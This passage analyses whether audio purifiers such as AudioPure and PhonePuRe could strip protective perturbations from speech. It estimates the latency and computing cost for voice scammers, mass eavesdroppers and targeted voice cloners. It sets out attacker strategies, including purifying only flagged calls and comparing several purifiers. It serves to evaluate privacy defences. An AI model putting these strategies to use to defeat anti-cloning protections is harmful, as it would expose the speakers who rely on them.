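Fan and colleagues timed the purifiers on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. AudioPure took 0.152 seconds per second of speech, and PhonePuRe took 1.405 seconds. Halving the number of repair steps in PhonePuRe cut its time to 0.866 seconds and worked nearly as well.

An automated scammer has to answer within a second or so to sound natural. It could run AudioPure on each second of speech as it arrives, so only the last piece would remain when the victim stopped talking, adding roughly 0.15 seconds to the pause. PhonePuRe at full strength would need about 14 seconds for a ten-second reply, so it would finish at least four seconds after the victim stopped talking. It also needs a transcript, which the scammer lacks if the perturbation has worked. Its repair stage can run without one, but in the cloning tests this lowered the acceptance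 rate for AntiFake only from 76.2% to 71.9%. No one has tested whether either purifier would restore the words of a caller using AudioShield or Neural Voice Camouflage.

An eavesdropper who monitors calls as they happen doesn't have to reply, so a delay of several seconds hardly matters, but the total amount of computing does. At the measured speeds, purifying 100,000 hours of calls a day would keep about 630 of these cards busy with AudioPure and more than 5,800 with PhonePuRe. The eavesdropper could avoid most of that computing by purifying only suspicious calls. Running two different recognisers would help to find them, because the transcripts would disagree if a perturbation ruined only one. The intact transcript might then make purification unnecessary.

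Someone interested in one caller has few such limits. PhonePuRe would need about seven minutes for a five-minute recording, and Fan and colleagues note that voice cloners usually have plenty of time and only a few recordings to clean. Such a person can compare several purifiers, keep the best result, and try again when a better purifier appears. If they want the words, they can listen to the recording, since a protective perturbation has to leave speech clear to people.
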